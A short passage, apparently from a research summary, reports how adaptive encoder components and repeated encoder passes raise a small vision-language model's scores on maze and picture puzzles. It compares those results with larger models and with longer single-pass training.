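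They then added a component that adapts the encoder's processing to the question, which raised the score to 87.8%. Running part of the encoder up to three times in a row raised it to 93.2%, compared with 78.3% for GPT-6 Astra, which was tested on a sample of 60 mazes. But on harder or altered pictures of all six kinds, the small model averaged 43.9%, while GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon scored more than 70% without special training.

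Repeated runs through the encoder improve results on these puzzles, but a comparison with Qwen2.5-VL suggests that more training can do the same for a single pass. With about the same total training compute, a single-pass version that received three times as many training updates averaged 49.9% over ordinary and harder pictures, and the repeated version averaged 48.5%. The single-pass model's earlier errors were therefore not all due to a fixed limit on what one pass can compute, although the longer training weakened its general abilities.
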